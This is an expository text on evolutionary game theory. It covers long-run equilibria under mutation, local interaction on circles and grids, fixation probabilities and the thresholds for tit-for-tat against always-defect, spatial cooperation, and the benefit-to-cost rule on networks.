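With b = 3 and c = 1, TFT is risk-dominant if another round follows with probability above one half. When that probability is between one third and one half, TFT players can resist a few defectors, but the long-run equilibrium is still AllD. At w = 0.9 and with 100 players, seven mutations can move the population from AllD to TFT, while moving it back takes 94 mutations. But if unconditional cooperators are also available, they can replace TFT players through a series of single changes, and the return to AllD no longer requires many simultaneous mutations.

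### How long the long run is

Kandori and colleagues acknowledged that their long-run equilibrium might arrive too late to matter in a large population. The table shows how quickly this problem grows in the dormitory example. The payoffs and the mutation rate of 0.1 stay the same, and a system is assumed to spread once it has the required share of users.

| Students | Changes that upset the worse outcome | Average wait for them | Changes that upset the better outcome |
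|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 78 periods | 7 |
| 20 | 7 | 420 periods | 14 |
| 40 | 14 | 54,000 periods | 27 |
| 100 | 34 | about 14 billion periods | 67 |

The required share stays at one third as the population grows, but the probability that so many players change independently falls exponentially. Kandori and colleagues gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which is widely regarded as inefficient but has so many users that random individual switches could not plausibly replace it. In a large well-mixed population, the starting point therefore predicts behaviour over any realistic period better than the long-run equilibrium does.

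Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that this conclusion depends on who meets whom. In his model the players stand in a circle and deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose the dormitory has a circular corridor and students work only with the people next door. A student with one neighbour on each system expects 1 from the better system and 0.5 from the worse one, so she chooses the better one. A single user of the better system can therefore convert both neighbours if they reconsider before she changes back. Two adjacent users will keep it, since each has the other as a neighbour, and it spreads from them in both directions.

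When players on a circle have k neighbours on each side, a risk-dominant strategy can spread from k adjacent players, because it is the best reply whenever half of a player's neighbours use it. Weidenholzer compares the wait for the risk-dominant outcome on the circle, which is of order ε^(−k), with the wait in a well-mixed population, which is of order ε^(−x*N), where x* is the share the strategy needs. Only the second exponent depends on the population size N. Leaving the risk-dominant outcome on the circle takes at least about N/(k + 1) mutations, because any surviving cluster of k + 1 players regrows. The circle therefore selects the same outcome as the well-mixed population if N exceeds (k + 1)², but reaches it much sooner.

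Ellison illustrated the difference with 100 players and a strategy that needs 33 users among a player's opponents. Halving the mutation rate makes convergence take about twice as long when each player has two neighbours, but 2³³ (more than eight billion) times as long in the well-mixed population.

Local interaction speeds up the spread of the risk-dominant strategy even when everyone would earn more if all played the other one. In Bergin and Lipman's game, a player whose neighbours are evenly split between the two strategies expects 4 from strategy 1 and 5 from strategy 2. Small clusters of strategy 2 therefore spread around the circle and lower everyone's payoff from 8 to 6.

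Most people deal with both neighbours and strangers, and adding strangers can stop the better system from spreading. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, study players who respond to their two immediate neighbours and two people drawn at random from the whole population. With the dormitory's payoffs, a player adopts the better system only if at least two of these four use it. Someone at the edge of a small cluster has one neighbour who uses it, but the two strangers probably don't, so small clusters shrink when errors are rare. Ellison and colleagues proved that if the error rate is above 0.065, the expected wait for convergence stays bounded however large the population becomes. At an error rate of 0.1, more than 85 per cent of the players end up using the better system.

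Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young have a result for well-mixed populations. If players make enough errors, and are less likely to make errors that would lose them more payoff, the population quickly gets close to the risk-dominant outcome. With that many errors, the other outcome is no longer stable. In Kandori and colleagues' argument, by contrast, both outcomes remain stable and mutations become vanishingly rare. As mutations become rarer, the theory predicts a single outcome more clearly, but the population takes longer to reach it.

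### Mutation rates that depend on how things are going

Counting mutations is enough only if they are about equally likely in every state, a premise Bergin and Lipman doubted. If mutations represent experiments, players who already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to try something new, while players who earn 6 may experiment in the hope of reaching the better outcome.

Suppose that the mutation rate is ε where the population is heading for the poorer outcome and ε^α where it is heading for the better one, with α above 1. In a large population, leaving the better outcome takes two fifths of the players and leaving the poorer one takes three fifths. The probabilities are then of order

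ε^(2αN/5) and ε^(3N/5).

When α exceeds 3/2, the population is less likely to leave the better outcome than the poorer one, and the selection reverses. Weidenholzer works through α = 2 with 101 players. Leaving the better outcome takes 40 mutations, but each occurs at the square of the ordinary rate, so together they are as improbable as 80 ordinary ones. Leaving the poorer outcome takes 60 ordinary mutations, so the population spends nearly all its time at the better outcome.

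Bergin and Lipman's theorem generalizes this example. Without mutation, the process can have stationary distributions that divide time between two stable outcomes in any proportion. For any mutation model that meets a few mild conditions, each stationary distribution of the mutation-free process is the limit under some choice of state-dependent mutation rates that shrink to zero. Which outcome is selected therefore depends entirely on the assumption about rates.

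For this to happen, the rates have to shrink at different speeds. If mutation is ten times rarer near the better outcome, that constant factor has no effect in the limit, but it may still matter at the rates people exhibit. If it takes 40 mutations to leave the better outcome and 60 to leave the other, the comparison is roughly between (ε/10)^40 and ε^60, and the limit result holds only when ε is below about 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the better outcome is more durable.

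Which outcome lasts depends on why players deviate. Blume compares a constant error rate with log-linear choice, under which a player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/β), so errors that lose more payoff are rarer. In Bergin and Lipman's game, a player who deviates alone loses 4 from the better outcome and 6 from the poorer one. Log-linear errors therefore make the poorer, risk-dominant outcome even more durable. Experiments driven by dissatisfaction have the opposite effect, because they depend on how much a player earns and not on how much she would lose by deviating. Bergin and Lipman concluded that economists need a model of why mutations occur before they can use them to select an outcome, and did not claim that either account was right.

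Weidenholzer describes a reply by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that again relies on neighbours. On a circle, k adjacent mutations are enough to start the spread of the risk-dominant strategy. If the relevant mutation rate is squared, those k mutations are as unlikely as 2k at the original rate, but this number still doesn't grow with the population. The number needed to leave the risk-dominant outcome does grow, so on a large enough circle the theory still predicts that outcome, which is the poorer one in this game.

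### Learning that is itself noisy

In Kandori and colleagues' model, a population leaves a stable outcome only when many players mutate almost at once, because those who reconsider never choose the worse strategy. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) replaced these players with less reliable learners. At random moments, a player checks her recent payoff, which depends partly on luck, and gives up her strategy if the payoff is lower than she hoped. She then copies a randomly chosen member of the population, with a small chance of copying wrongly.

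In Binmore and Samuelson's model, a single copying error is enough to start an escape from an equilibrium. Players who have a run of bad luck can then abandon a good strategy and copy an inferior one, so the newcomer's strategy may spread despite its disadvantage, much as a lone TFT player's can in the Moran process. For 100 players, a mutation rate of 0.001 and a threshold of 33 opponents, the expected wait for an escape is about 300,000 periods, compared with about 1.7 × 10^72 in Kandori and colleagues' model.

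Noisy learning can also select a different outcome. Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the probabilities that a player who reviews her strategy abandons the first or the second one when a share x of a large population plays the first. The population spends most of its time at the first outcome if

∫ ln g₂(x) dx > ∫ ln g₁(x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

In one of their examples the probabilities of abandonment are as follows.

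| | Against the first strategy | Against the second strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the first | 0 | 0.75 |
| Playing the second | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each row adds up to 0.75, so neither strategy is risk-dominant and each basin covers half the states. Counting mutations would therefore give a tie. Here g₁ = 0.75(1 − x) and g₂ = 0.5 − 0.25x, and the two integrals differ by ln(4/3). The population spends (4/3)^N times as long at the first outcome as at the second, or about three trillion times as long when N = 100. The first outcome is also better for everyone, and it is still selected after a small change in the payoffs that makes the second risk-dominant.

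The results differ because noisy learners cross a basin of attraction one player at a time. Players at the first outcome are almost never disappointed, so the first steps away from it are very unlikely. In a model where several players can mutate at once, the population can jump across the basin, so only the basin's width determines which outcome lasts.

Binmore and Samuelson also let the learning rules compete, and found conditions under which the surviving rules select the risk-dominant outcome. Their model therefore does not always select the better outcome over the risk-dominant one. Which outcome lasts depends on how many steps it takes to leave each one and how strongly payoffs discourage each step.

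Noisy learning also affects games such as the snowdrift game, in which a mixture of strategies is stable but a population playing only one strategy is not. If mutation becomes rare while the population size stays fixed, one strategy eventually dies out by chance, and the population is uniform almost all the time. If the population becomes large before mutation becomes rare, it stays near the stable mixture. Binmore and Samuelson considered it more useful to take the large-population limit first.

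### More than two strategies

*Evolution of Equilibria in the Long-Run* (Kandori and Rob, 1995) extends the theory to games with any number of strategies and gives a general procedure for finding the long-run equilibrium. In a game of pure coordination, where players earn something only if their choices match, this equilibrium is the outcome that is best for everyone.

Suppose the dormitory has three systems, A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 1 to each student in a matching pair. The table shows what share of the students must change systems at random to move the dormitory directly from everyone using one system to everyone using another.

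| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 75% |
| B | 40% | – | 67% |
| C | 25% | 33% | – |

A tree now needs an arrow out of each of the two outcomes that are not its target. Each arrow requires some share of the population to change at random, and the tree's total is the sum of these shares. The smallest total for A is 40 + 25 = 65 per cent, with direct moves from B and C. The smallest total for B is 25 + 60 = 85 per cent, with C reaching B through A. The smallest total for C is 40 + 75 = 115 per cent. System A has the lowest total, so it is the long-run equilibrium.

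Ellison later found a test that often makes it unnecessary to draw trees. The radius of an outcome is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population out of its basin. The coradius is the number needed to reach the outcome from the state that requires the most mutations. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the outcome is the long-run equilibrium, and the wait for it is at most of order ε^(−coradius). For system A, the radius is 60 per cent of the population and the coradius is 40 per cent.

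Kandori and Rob also applied their procedure to games with strategic complementarities, in which a player gains more from doing more of some activity when others also do more of it. An example is a joint project in which one person's effort makes another's more productive. In these games, the shape of the best replies helps to identify the long-run equilibrium.

Risk dominance compares only two strategies. For games with more strategies, the corresponding property is ½-dominance. A strategy is ½-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever at least half of the population uses it. Toshimasa Maruta, Kandori and Rob, and Ellison each showed that a ½-dominant strategy is the long-run equilibrium in a large enough population, but many games have no such strategy.

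Even a strategy that nobody has reason to use can change which outcome lasts. Weidenholzer illustrates this objection, Kim and Wong's, with a game in which A is risk-dominant, B is better for everyone, and a third strategy, C, is worse than both against any opponent.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −2W |
| B | 0 | 4 | −W |
| C | −3W | −3W | −3W |

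If W is large enough, one mutant playing C lowers A-players' payoffs so much more than B-players' that B becomes everyone else's best reply. A single mutation is then enough to move the population away from everyone playing A, but in a large population it is not enough to move it away from everyone playing B. The example needs extreme payoffs, since with 100 players W has to be nearly 300, while no payoff in the original game exceeds 4.

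On a circle where players interact only with their immediate neighbours, a mutant playing B harms just two others. They may switch to B, but A then spreads back from the players on either side. Weidenholzer found that in large populations on the circle, a risk-dominant strategy is still selected when dominated strategies are added. However, when three strategies compete and none is ½-dominant, the circle and the well-mixed population can have different long-run equilibria.

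## Three tests of whether a population favours cooperation, compared on one game

Evolutionary stability, risk dominance and the one-third rule each set a minimum benefit-to-cost ratio for TFT against AllD in the repeated donation game. All three minimums follow from the same comparison of the two strategies' payoffs.

### One payoff difference and three thresholds

A game consists of a first round and, on average, w/(1 − w) later rounds. In the first round a TFT player pays c and an AllD player doesn't, while both receive b equally often. In later rounds only pairs of TFT players cooperate, and each of them earns b − c per round. If a share x of a large population plays TFT, a TFT player is therefore ahead of an AllD player by

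x(b − c)w/(1 − w) − c.

This difference is zero at the invasion barrier and positive above it. TFT resists invasion by AllD if the difference is positive when almost everyone plays TFT (x = 1). TFT is risk-dominant if the difference is positive at x = 1/2. By the one-third rule, selection favours a single TFT player taking over if the difference is positive at x = 1/3. Solving each condition for b/c gives the thresholds that Nowak lists.

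| Property of TFT | Condition on payoffs | Threshold for b/c | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists invasion by AllD | R > T | 1/w | 2 | 1.11 |
| Is risk-dominant | R + S > T + P | (2 − w)/w | 3 | 1.22 |
| Has a better than neutral chance of taking over | R + 2S > T + 2P | (3 − 2w)/w | 4 | 1.33 |

Each threshold exceeds the one before it by (1 − w)/w. The three are nearly equal when relationships are long (w close to 1), but at w = 0.1 they are 10, 19 and 28.

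The next table applies the tests to three benefit-to-cost ratios at w = 0.5, where a game lasts two rounds on average.

| b/c | Invasion barrier | Resists invasion | Risk-dominant | Better than neutral chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2/3 | Yes | No | No |
| 3.5 | 2/5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cooperation resists invasion if it survives once it is common. At b/c = 2.5, a population of TFT players recovers as long as fewer than a third of them switch to AllD. But over the long run the population spends more time at AllD, because about two thirds of the players must switch to move it from AllD to TFT, and only a third to move it back.

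When cooperation is risk-dominant, as it is at b/c = 3.5, it holds most of the time in the long run. But a single TFT player among defectors is still less likely to take over at that ratio than if strategy made no difference. At b/c = 5 the player is more likely to take over than if strategy made no difference, so selection helps cooperation start from one player, although that player will still usually fail.

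These thresholds are for large populations. In a finite population with c = 1, TFT is risk-dominant at b/c = 3.5 only if there are more than 20 players. At b/c = 5, it needs more than 8 players to be risk-dominant and more than 20 to have a better than neutral chance of taking over.

The three thresholds differ because the advantage of reciprocating depends on how many others do it. The same is true of reputation, for which Nowak gets the same formulas with w replaced by q, the probability of knowing another player's reputation. Between relatives, the advantage of helping doesn't depend on how many others help. If a player adds a fraction r of her partner's payoff to her own, where r is their relatedness, then cooperating gains her rb − c whatever the partner does. Cooperation therefore passes all three tests when r exceeds c/b and fails all three when r is below it.

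### Why comparing takeovers leads to risk dominance

The third test compares TFT's fixation probability with 1/N. Comparing it with AllD's fixation probability leads to the second test instead. For any strategies A and B in the Moran process, Taylor and colleagues give the ratio of the two probabilities as

ρ_A/ρ_B = (f_1/g_1)(f_2/g_2)⋯(f_{N−1}/g_{N−1}),

where f_i and g_i are again the fitness of A-players and B-players when there are i A-players. Under weak selection the logarithm of this product is approximately δ times the sum of the payoff differences F_i − G_i. Each composition of the population counts once in this sum. Since the payoff difference changes in a straight line as A spreads, its average over all compositions equals its value when half the population plays A. That value is positive when R + S exceeds T + P.

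In the comparison with 1/N, the weights N − i favour compositions where A is rare, which moves the average to one third.

The ratio ρ_A/ρ_B also determines the long run when mutations are rare. The population is then uniform almost all the time and changes only when a mutant takes over. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the time spent at A relative to B is ρ_A/ρ_B. Carrying out the sum exactly gives

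R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2),

which is the condition Kandori and colleagues found for finite populations by counting mutations. The two traditions therefore agree on which strategy is more common, although they describe the moves between uniform states differently.

They agree less on how much more common it is. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, show that under pairwise comparison the ratio is

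ρ_A/ρ_B = exp{δ[(R + S − T − P)N/2 − R + P]}

at any strength of selection. The following values are for 100 players, w = 0.5 and c = 1. A neutral newcomer would take over with probability 1 per cent.

| b/c | Chance that one TFT player replaces AllD (δ = 0.001) | Chance that one AllD player replaces TFT (δ = 0.001) | Time at TFT (δ = 0.001) | Time at TFT (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.974% | 1.002% | 49.3% | 5.7% |
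| 3.5 | 0.990% | 0.970% | 50.5% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 1.013% | 0.924% | 52.3% | 99.99% |

At b/c = 3.5 and δ = 0.001, a single newcomer playing either strategy is less likely to take over than a neutral one, but AllD's chance is lower than TFT's, so TFT is slightly more common in the long run. A strategy that selection "favours" in this sense may make up the population barely more than half the time. Stronger selection widens the gap between the strategies but also makes takeover by either one less likely. At δ = 1 and the same b/c, the population spends about 485 million times as long at TFT as at AllD, yet a single TFT player among defectors has only about a one in 40 billion chance of taking over. Antal and colleagues note that such a population can take a very long time to show its long-run behaviour.

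### When mutation is frequent

People try new things often, so the assumption of rare mutation fits them poorly. Antal and colleagues say the assumption requires a mutation rate far below 1/N², which is one in 10,000 for a population of 100. They show that the same condition determines which strategy is more common at any mutation rate, provided mutation is equally likely in both directions.

Their argument relies on symmetry. If the two sides of the condition are equal, A's advantage when there are j A-players equals B's advantage when there are j B-players. Swapping the names of the strategies would then leave the process unchanged, so each strategy makes up half the population on average. Raising R or S from there makes A more common, and raising T or P makes B more common.

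The result also covers games without two stable outcomes. In a snowdrift game with R = 10, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 1, cooperators are more common in populations of 19 or more and defectors in populations of 17 or fewer. With 18 players, the two types are equally common. Population size would not affect which type is more common if players also played against themselves.

The proof requires that a player's payoff be a sum over her partners and that copying depend only on the difference between the two strategies' payoffs. Pairwise comparison meets both conditions. The standard Moran process meets the second condition only under weak selection, because an individual's chance of reproducing depends on the ratio of fitnesses.

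### Strong selection and rare mutation

Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, worked out what happens in that process when fitness equals payoff and mutations become vanishingly rare. All payoffs must be positive. If each strategy is the best reply to itself, a large population spends nearly all its time at the first one when

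∫ ln[S + (R − S)x] dx > ∫ ln[P + (T − P)x] dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

Without the logarithms, the two sides would be (R + S)/2 and (T + P)/2, and the condition would be risk dominance. The logarithm lowers the score of a strategy whose payoff varies a lot with the composition of the population, because a large drop in payoff at some compositions lowers the score more than an equal gain at others raises it.

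Fudenberg and colleagues give this example.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 24 |

B is risk-dominant, because 1 + 24 exceeds 16 + 8, and everyone earns more if all play B. Yet a large population ends up at A. A single B-player among A-players earns 1 while they earn 16, so her fitness is one sixteenth of theirs. A single A-player among B-players earns 8 while they earn 24, so her fitness is one third of theirs. The payoff differences, 15 and 16, are almost the same, but the ratios make A much harder to invade than B. With 100 players and equal mutation rates, the population spends about nine million times as long at A as at B.

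Here the result differs even from that of Binmore and Samuelson's model of noisy learners. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that in that model a strategy that is both risk-dominant and better for everyone always prevails.

Adding the same amount to every payoff can also change the outcome. It makes no difference to players who choose a best reply, but it brings the ratios between payoffs closer to 1. With 99 added to each payoff in the example, a large population ends up at B. Since fitness is 1 − δ + δ times the payoff, setting δ = 0.01 has the same effect as adding 99. This is why the process agrees with risk dominance when selection is weak and can depart from it when selection is strong.

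The departure can work against cooperation. With b/c = 3.5 and w = 0.5 again, and c = 1, TFT is risk-dominant. At δ = 1/3, fitness is proportional to the payoff plus 2, which gives the following values.

| | Against TFT | Against AllD |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 7 | 1 |
| AllD | 5.5 | 2 |

A lone TFT player among defectors has about half their fitness, while a lone defector among TFT players has almost four fifths of theirs. The average logarithm is 1.270 for TFT and 1.283 for AllD, so a large population ends up at AllD. A population of 100 players spends about 6 per cent of its time at TFT, but would spend 99.9 per cent there under pairwise comparison with the same δ. At b/c = 5, TFT prevails under both rules.

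Passing the second test therefore establishes the long-run outcome only for some ways of copying. A modeller who expects strong selection also has to know whether people respond to differences in success or to ratios of success.

### Mutation rates and additional strategies

*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) reduces the long-run calculation for more than two strategies to the uniform states, in which everyone plays the same strategy. The probability of moving from everyone playing i to everyone playing j is the probability that a j-mutant appears, multiplied by its fixation probability. With three strategies, the stationary distribution of the resulting three-by-three table of probabilities gives the share of time the population spends in each uniform state. States in which three strategies coexist do not affect the result, because they almost never arise.

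They apply the method to a game in which each of three strategies is the only best reply to itself.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

They then make players of strategy 2 a hundred times less likely to mutate than the others.

| Population and mutation rates | Time at 1 | Time at 2 | Time at 3 |
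|---|---|---|---|
| 10 players, equal rates | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 10 players, strategy 2 mutates less | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 players, equal rates | 8.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| 50 players, strategy 2 mutates less | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

Such a constant factor makes no difference in the limit in Kandori and colleagues' model, but it does in Fudenberg and Imhof's, because one mutation can be enough to leave any of the three states. The common mutation rate cancels out, leaving the ratio between the rates. In a large population, the payoffs have a larger effect than that ratio.

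Under weak selection, even a small mutation bias can change which strategy is more common. At b/c = 3.5 and δ = 0.001, the population of 100 spent 1.02 times as long at TFT as at AllD. If TFT players mutated to AllD 5 per cent more often than AllD players mutated to TFT, AllD would be more common.

Adding strategies can overturn the results of all three tests, since each compares TFT only with AllD. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, study players who copy one another one at a time and are more likely to switch to the strategy with the higher payoff. The players choose among AllD, TFT, unconditional cooperation and win-stay, lose-shift, and never make a wrong move. With any finite number of rounds, a large enough population spends nearly all its time at AllD, even if TFT easily passes the tests, because unconditional cooperators again allow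 defectors to invade.

If the game never ends, the loss in the first round no longer counts and the invasion barrier disappears. If b is also more than twice c, large populations then spend two thirds of the time playing TFT and the remaining third playing win-stay, lose-shift. Fudenberg and Imhof prove that a long but finite game produces nearly the same split in populations of intermediate size. For any upper limit on population size, enough rounds will keep the barrier low enough for TFT to cross it by chance.

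## Cooperation among neighbours: clusters and the benefit-to-cost rule

In a well-mixed population playing the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators last only if they can respond to what their partners do. In 1992 Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May published simulations in which players had no memory and either always cooperated or always defected. Many cooperators still survived, because each player interacted only with its neighbours.

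### Clusters on a grid

The population occupies a square grid with one player per site. The game has a single parameter, T, as May explains in *Necessity and Chance*. Two cooperators who meet earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T (where T > 1), and all other payoffs are 0.

1. Every player plays the game with its eight neighbours, the sites a chess king could reach in one move, and adds up the payoffs.
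2. Every player compares its total with the totals of those neighbours.
3. All players switch at the same moment to the strategy of the highest scorer they can see, which may be their own.

Nothing is left to chance. In a well-mixed population with these payoffs, defectors would take over at any T above 1.

In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) works out when cooperators and defectors can spread. A lone cooperator scores 0 and disappears after one round. Four cooperators in a square score 3 each, while a defector beside them touches at most two of them and scores 2T, so the square grows if T is below 3/2. A lone defector among cooperators scores 8T, more than any cooperator can, and takes over all eight surrounding sites. In the resulting block of nine defectors, the middle one scores 0, those on the sides 3T and those at the corners 5T. If T is below 6/5, cooperators win back eight of the nine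 sites in the next round.

For larger clusters, the shape of the border matters. Along a straight border, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5, while the defector opposite has three and scores 3T, so cooperators advance if T is below 5/3. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5T. The cooperators around that corner also have cooperating neighbours further back who score 8, so defectors spread from the corner only if T is above 8/5.

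| T | Clusters that can keep growing | Typical result on a 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8/5 | Cooperators | Mostly cooperators, with lines of defectors running between them |
| 8/5 to 5/3 | Both | Clusters that constantly grow, collide and break up, with about 30 per cent cooperators |
| Above 5/3 | Defectors | Mostly defectors, with a few static clusters of cooperators |

In the middle range, almost every starting arrangement leads to the same final share of cooperators, but outside that range the final share depends strongly on the starting arrangement.

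Nowak and May's original version also let each player play against itself, which makes sense if a site holds an organised group. This adds 1 to every cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's, so the middle range becomes 9/5 to 2. May reports that cooperators make up about 31.8 per cent of the population in this range.

Clusters protect cooperators because those at the border copy the more successful cooperators inside. At T = 2, without self-play, a cooperator on a straight border scores 5 and the defector opposite scores 6. The cooperator still doesn't switch, because the cooperators one row behind it score 8.

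These thresholds do not carry over directly to the donation game, where a cooperator who meets a defector loses c. In Nowak and May's game, that cooperator earns 0, the same as two defectors who meet. According to EvoLudo, a collection of online tutorials by the mathematical biologist Christoph Hauert, T must be below roughly S + 5/3 when R is 1 for cooperating clusters to survive under this copying rule. In the donation game, this means the benefit must be more than four times the cost. Random variation in how players copy, or in the grid itself, tends to make the condition stricter.

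### Switching one at a time

Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that most social systems have no common clock that makes everyone switch at once. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, which starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous switching, they obtained the same elaborate pattern as Nowak and May. When players switched one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. This happened from any starting arrangement that included at least one defector. More cooperation survived when players reacted to out-of-date scores, and it increased with the length of the delay.

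May replied that simultaneous switching is sometimes realistic in biology. He and Nowak also ran simulations in which players switched at different times, stood at irregular positions and did not always copy the best scorer. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of T. In one of Nowak's examples, with T = 1.59, a block of nine cooperators spreads through a population of defectors even though players switch one at a time.

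Both results are consistent with the payoff calculations for borders between cooperators and defectors. Switching in random order makes borders ragged, and defectors do better along ragged borders because they touch more cooperators there. Huberman and Glance repeated a simulation with T in the middle range, where cooperators gain only along straight borders. Their objection therefore overturns the findings of intricate patterns and a constant share of cooperators, but not the finding that clusters survive at lower values of T.

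In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) concluded from a decade of such simulations that spatial structure reliably promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But the effect can be small. In *Game theory and physics*, Hauert and Szabó (2005) simulated the donation game on a grid where each player had four neighbours and players updated one at a time by pairwise comparison. Cooperators persisted only if the benefit was more than about 48 times the cost (c/(b − c) below about 0.021). Cooperators did considerably better when each player's four neighbours came from anywhere in the population, even though compact clusters are harder to form that way.

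### The snowdrift exception

In the snowdrift game, a player does best by doing the opposite of what her neighbour does, so cooperators gain less from clustering. As a result, a grid often supports fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, as Hauert and Doebeli reported in their 2004 paper, *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*. On EvoLudo, Hauert shows that the clusters in this game are small and thread-like.

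An example with a high cost shows why. Suppose that getting home is still worth 3 to each driver, but the cost of clearing the drift is 2.7 instead of 1. By Doebeli and Hauert's formula, 1 − c/(2b − c), a well-mixed population settles at 18 per cent cooperators. On a grid with four neighbours, a lone cooperator among defectors clears four drifts and earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, while each defector next to her earns 3 from her work alone. Her work benefits the players she competes with, whereas in a well-mixed population the benefit would be spread thinly over all the defectors.

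A square of four cooperators does better at first. Each earns 3.9, while the defectors beside them earn 3. But if one of those defectors switches to cooperation, a defector next to it then touches two cooperators and earns 6, more than any of the five cooperators.

Cells that release a costly enzyme to digest food face a similar game, according to EvoLudo. A cell does best by living off the food that others make available, but if no other cell produces the enzyme, it is better off producing its own.

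The effect of space in this game also depends on when players update. EvoLudo describes players who cooperate with some probability instead of always or never. If they all update at once, the average probability of cooperating is about 10 per cent on a grid, compared with 30 per cent in a well-mixed population. If they update one at a time, the grid promotes cooperation instead.

### From pictures to a rule

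Simulations of this kind show that neighbours can matter, but they don't give a general condition. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found one in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* by returning to weak selection and the fixation probability. They placed one cooperator at a random position in a network of defectors and calculated whether her chance of taking over exceeds 1/N.

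Weak selection produces a very different process from the grid simulations. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, compare two simulations on a 100 × 100 grid, using Nowak and May's payoffs with T = 1.7. At a selection strength of 0.1, cooperators and defectors form a lasting mixture. At 0.01, the pattern looks like random drift and one type soon takes over. Ohtsuki and colleagues' condition applies to the second case, where cooperators take over slightly more often than chance but do not visibly maintain their position on the grid.

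In their model, every player has k neighbours and plays the donation game with each of them. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. Reproduction follows the death-birth rule, in which a dead player's neighbours compete for its site in proportion to their fitness.

Consider a cooperator and a defector competing for the same site. Both had the dead player as a neighbour, so both received the same from her and this part of their payoffs cancels out. What remains depends on their other k − 1 neighbours. Let q(C|C) be the probability that a neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q(C|D) the probability that a neighbour of a defector does. The payoffs to compare are then

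cooperator: b(k − 1)q(C|C) − ck;

defector: b(k − 1)q(C|D).

The next step is to find how much the two probabilities differ. Selection is weak, so it hardly affects how players are arranged locally, and one can count pairs of neighbouring cooperators as if strategy did not affect reproduction.

- Suppose a defector dies and a cooperator's offspring fills the site. The parent is one cooperating neighbour of the new cooperator. The other k − 1 neighbours had a defector next to them, so each cooperates with probability q(C|D). The population gains 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) pairs on average.
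- Suppose a cooperator dies and a defector's offspring fills the site. The parent is a defector, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|C). The population loses (k − 1)q(C|C) pairs on average.

Without selection, these two events are equally common. The number of pairs is therefore steady when

(k − 1)q(C|C) = 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D).

On average, then, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperator among her other neighbours than the defector has. This extra neighbour corresponds to the parent in the count, since offspring start life next to the player they copy. Substituting the result into the two payoffs leaves a difference of b − ck, which is positive when

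b/c > k.

With four neighbours per player, the numbers are as follows.

| Cooperators in the population | Cooperators among a cooperator's other three neighbours | Cooperators among a defector's other three neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.8 |

If b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator in the first row earns 5 × 1.2 − 4 = 2 and the defector earns 1. The cooperator also earns 1 more than the defector in the other two rows. If b = 3 instead, the cooperator earns 1 less than the defector in every row.

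The advantage does not depend on how common cooperators are, so they do not face an invasion barrier as TFT does. Above the threshold, a single cooperator is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population, and a single defector is less likely. Below it, the reverse is true. The tests that gave three different thresholds for TFT all give the same one here.

### What the derivation assumes

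The calculation uses pair approximation, which describes a network only by how often each pair of player types occurs between neighbours. It assumes that once we know a player's strategy, knowing one neighbour's strategy doesn't help us predict another's. This is reasonable if a player's neighbours are not neighbours of each other. If many of them are, the network contains triangles, and the method ignores the correlations these create. Wang and colleagues list the conditions as an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone, no triangles, and selection weak enough that the local arrangement settles much faster than the overall share of cooperators changes.

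Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on several kinds of network, including circles, grids and networks with random links, only some of which gave every player the same number of neighbours. The networks had 100 or 500 players, with an average of two to ten neighbours each. For each setting they ran a million simulations with δ = 0.01 and counted how often a single cooperator took over. They needed that many runs because the chance of a takeover is close to 1 per cent in a population of 100, and the game shifts it by only a fraction of a percentage point.

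The simulated thresholds were close to k, but generally somewhat above it. A benefit-to-cost ratio above k was therefore necessary for selection to favour cooperators, but not always sufficient. The fit was poorest when players had different numbers of neighbours and the average was ten, and it improved when the population had 500 players. It was slightly worse for scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours, than for other random networks.

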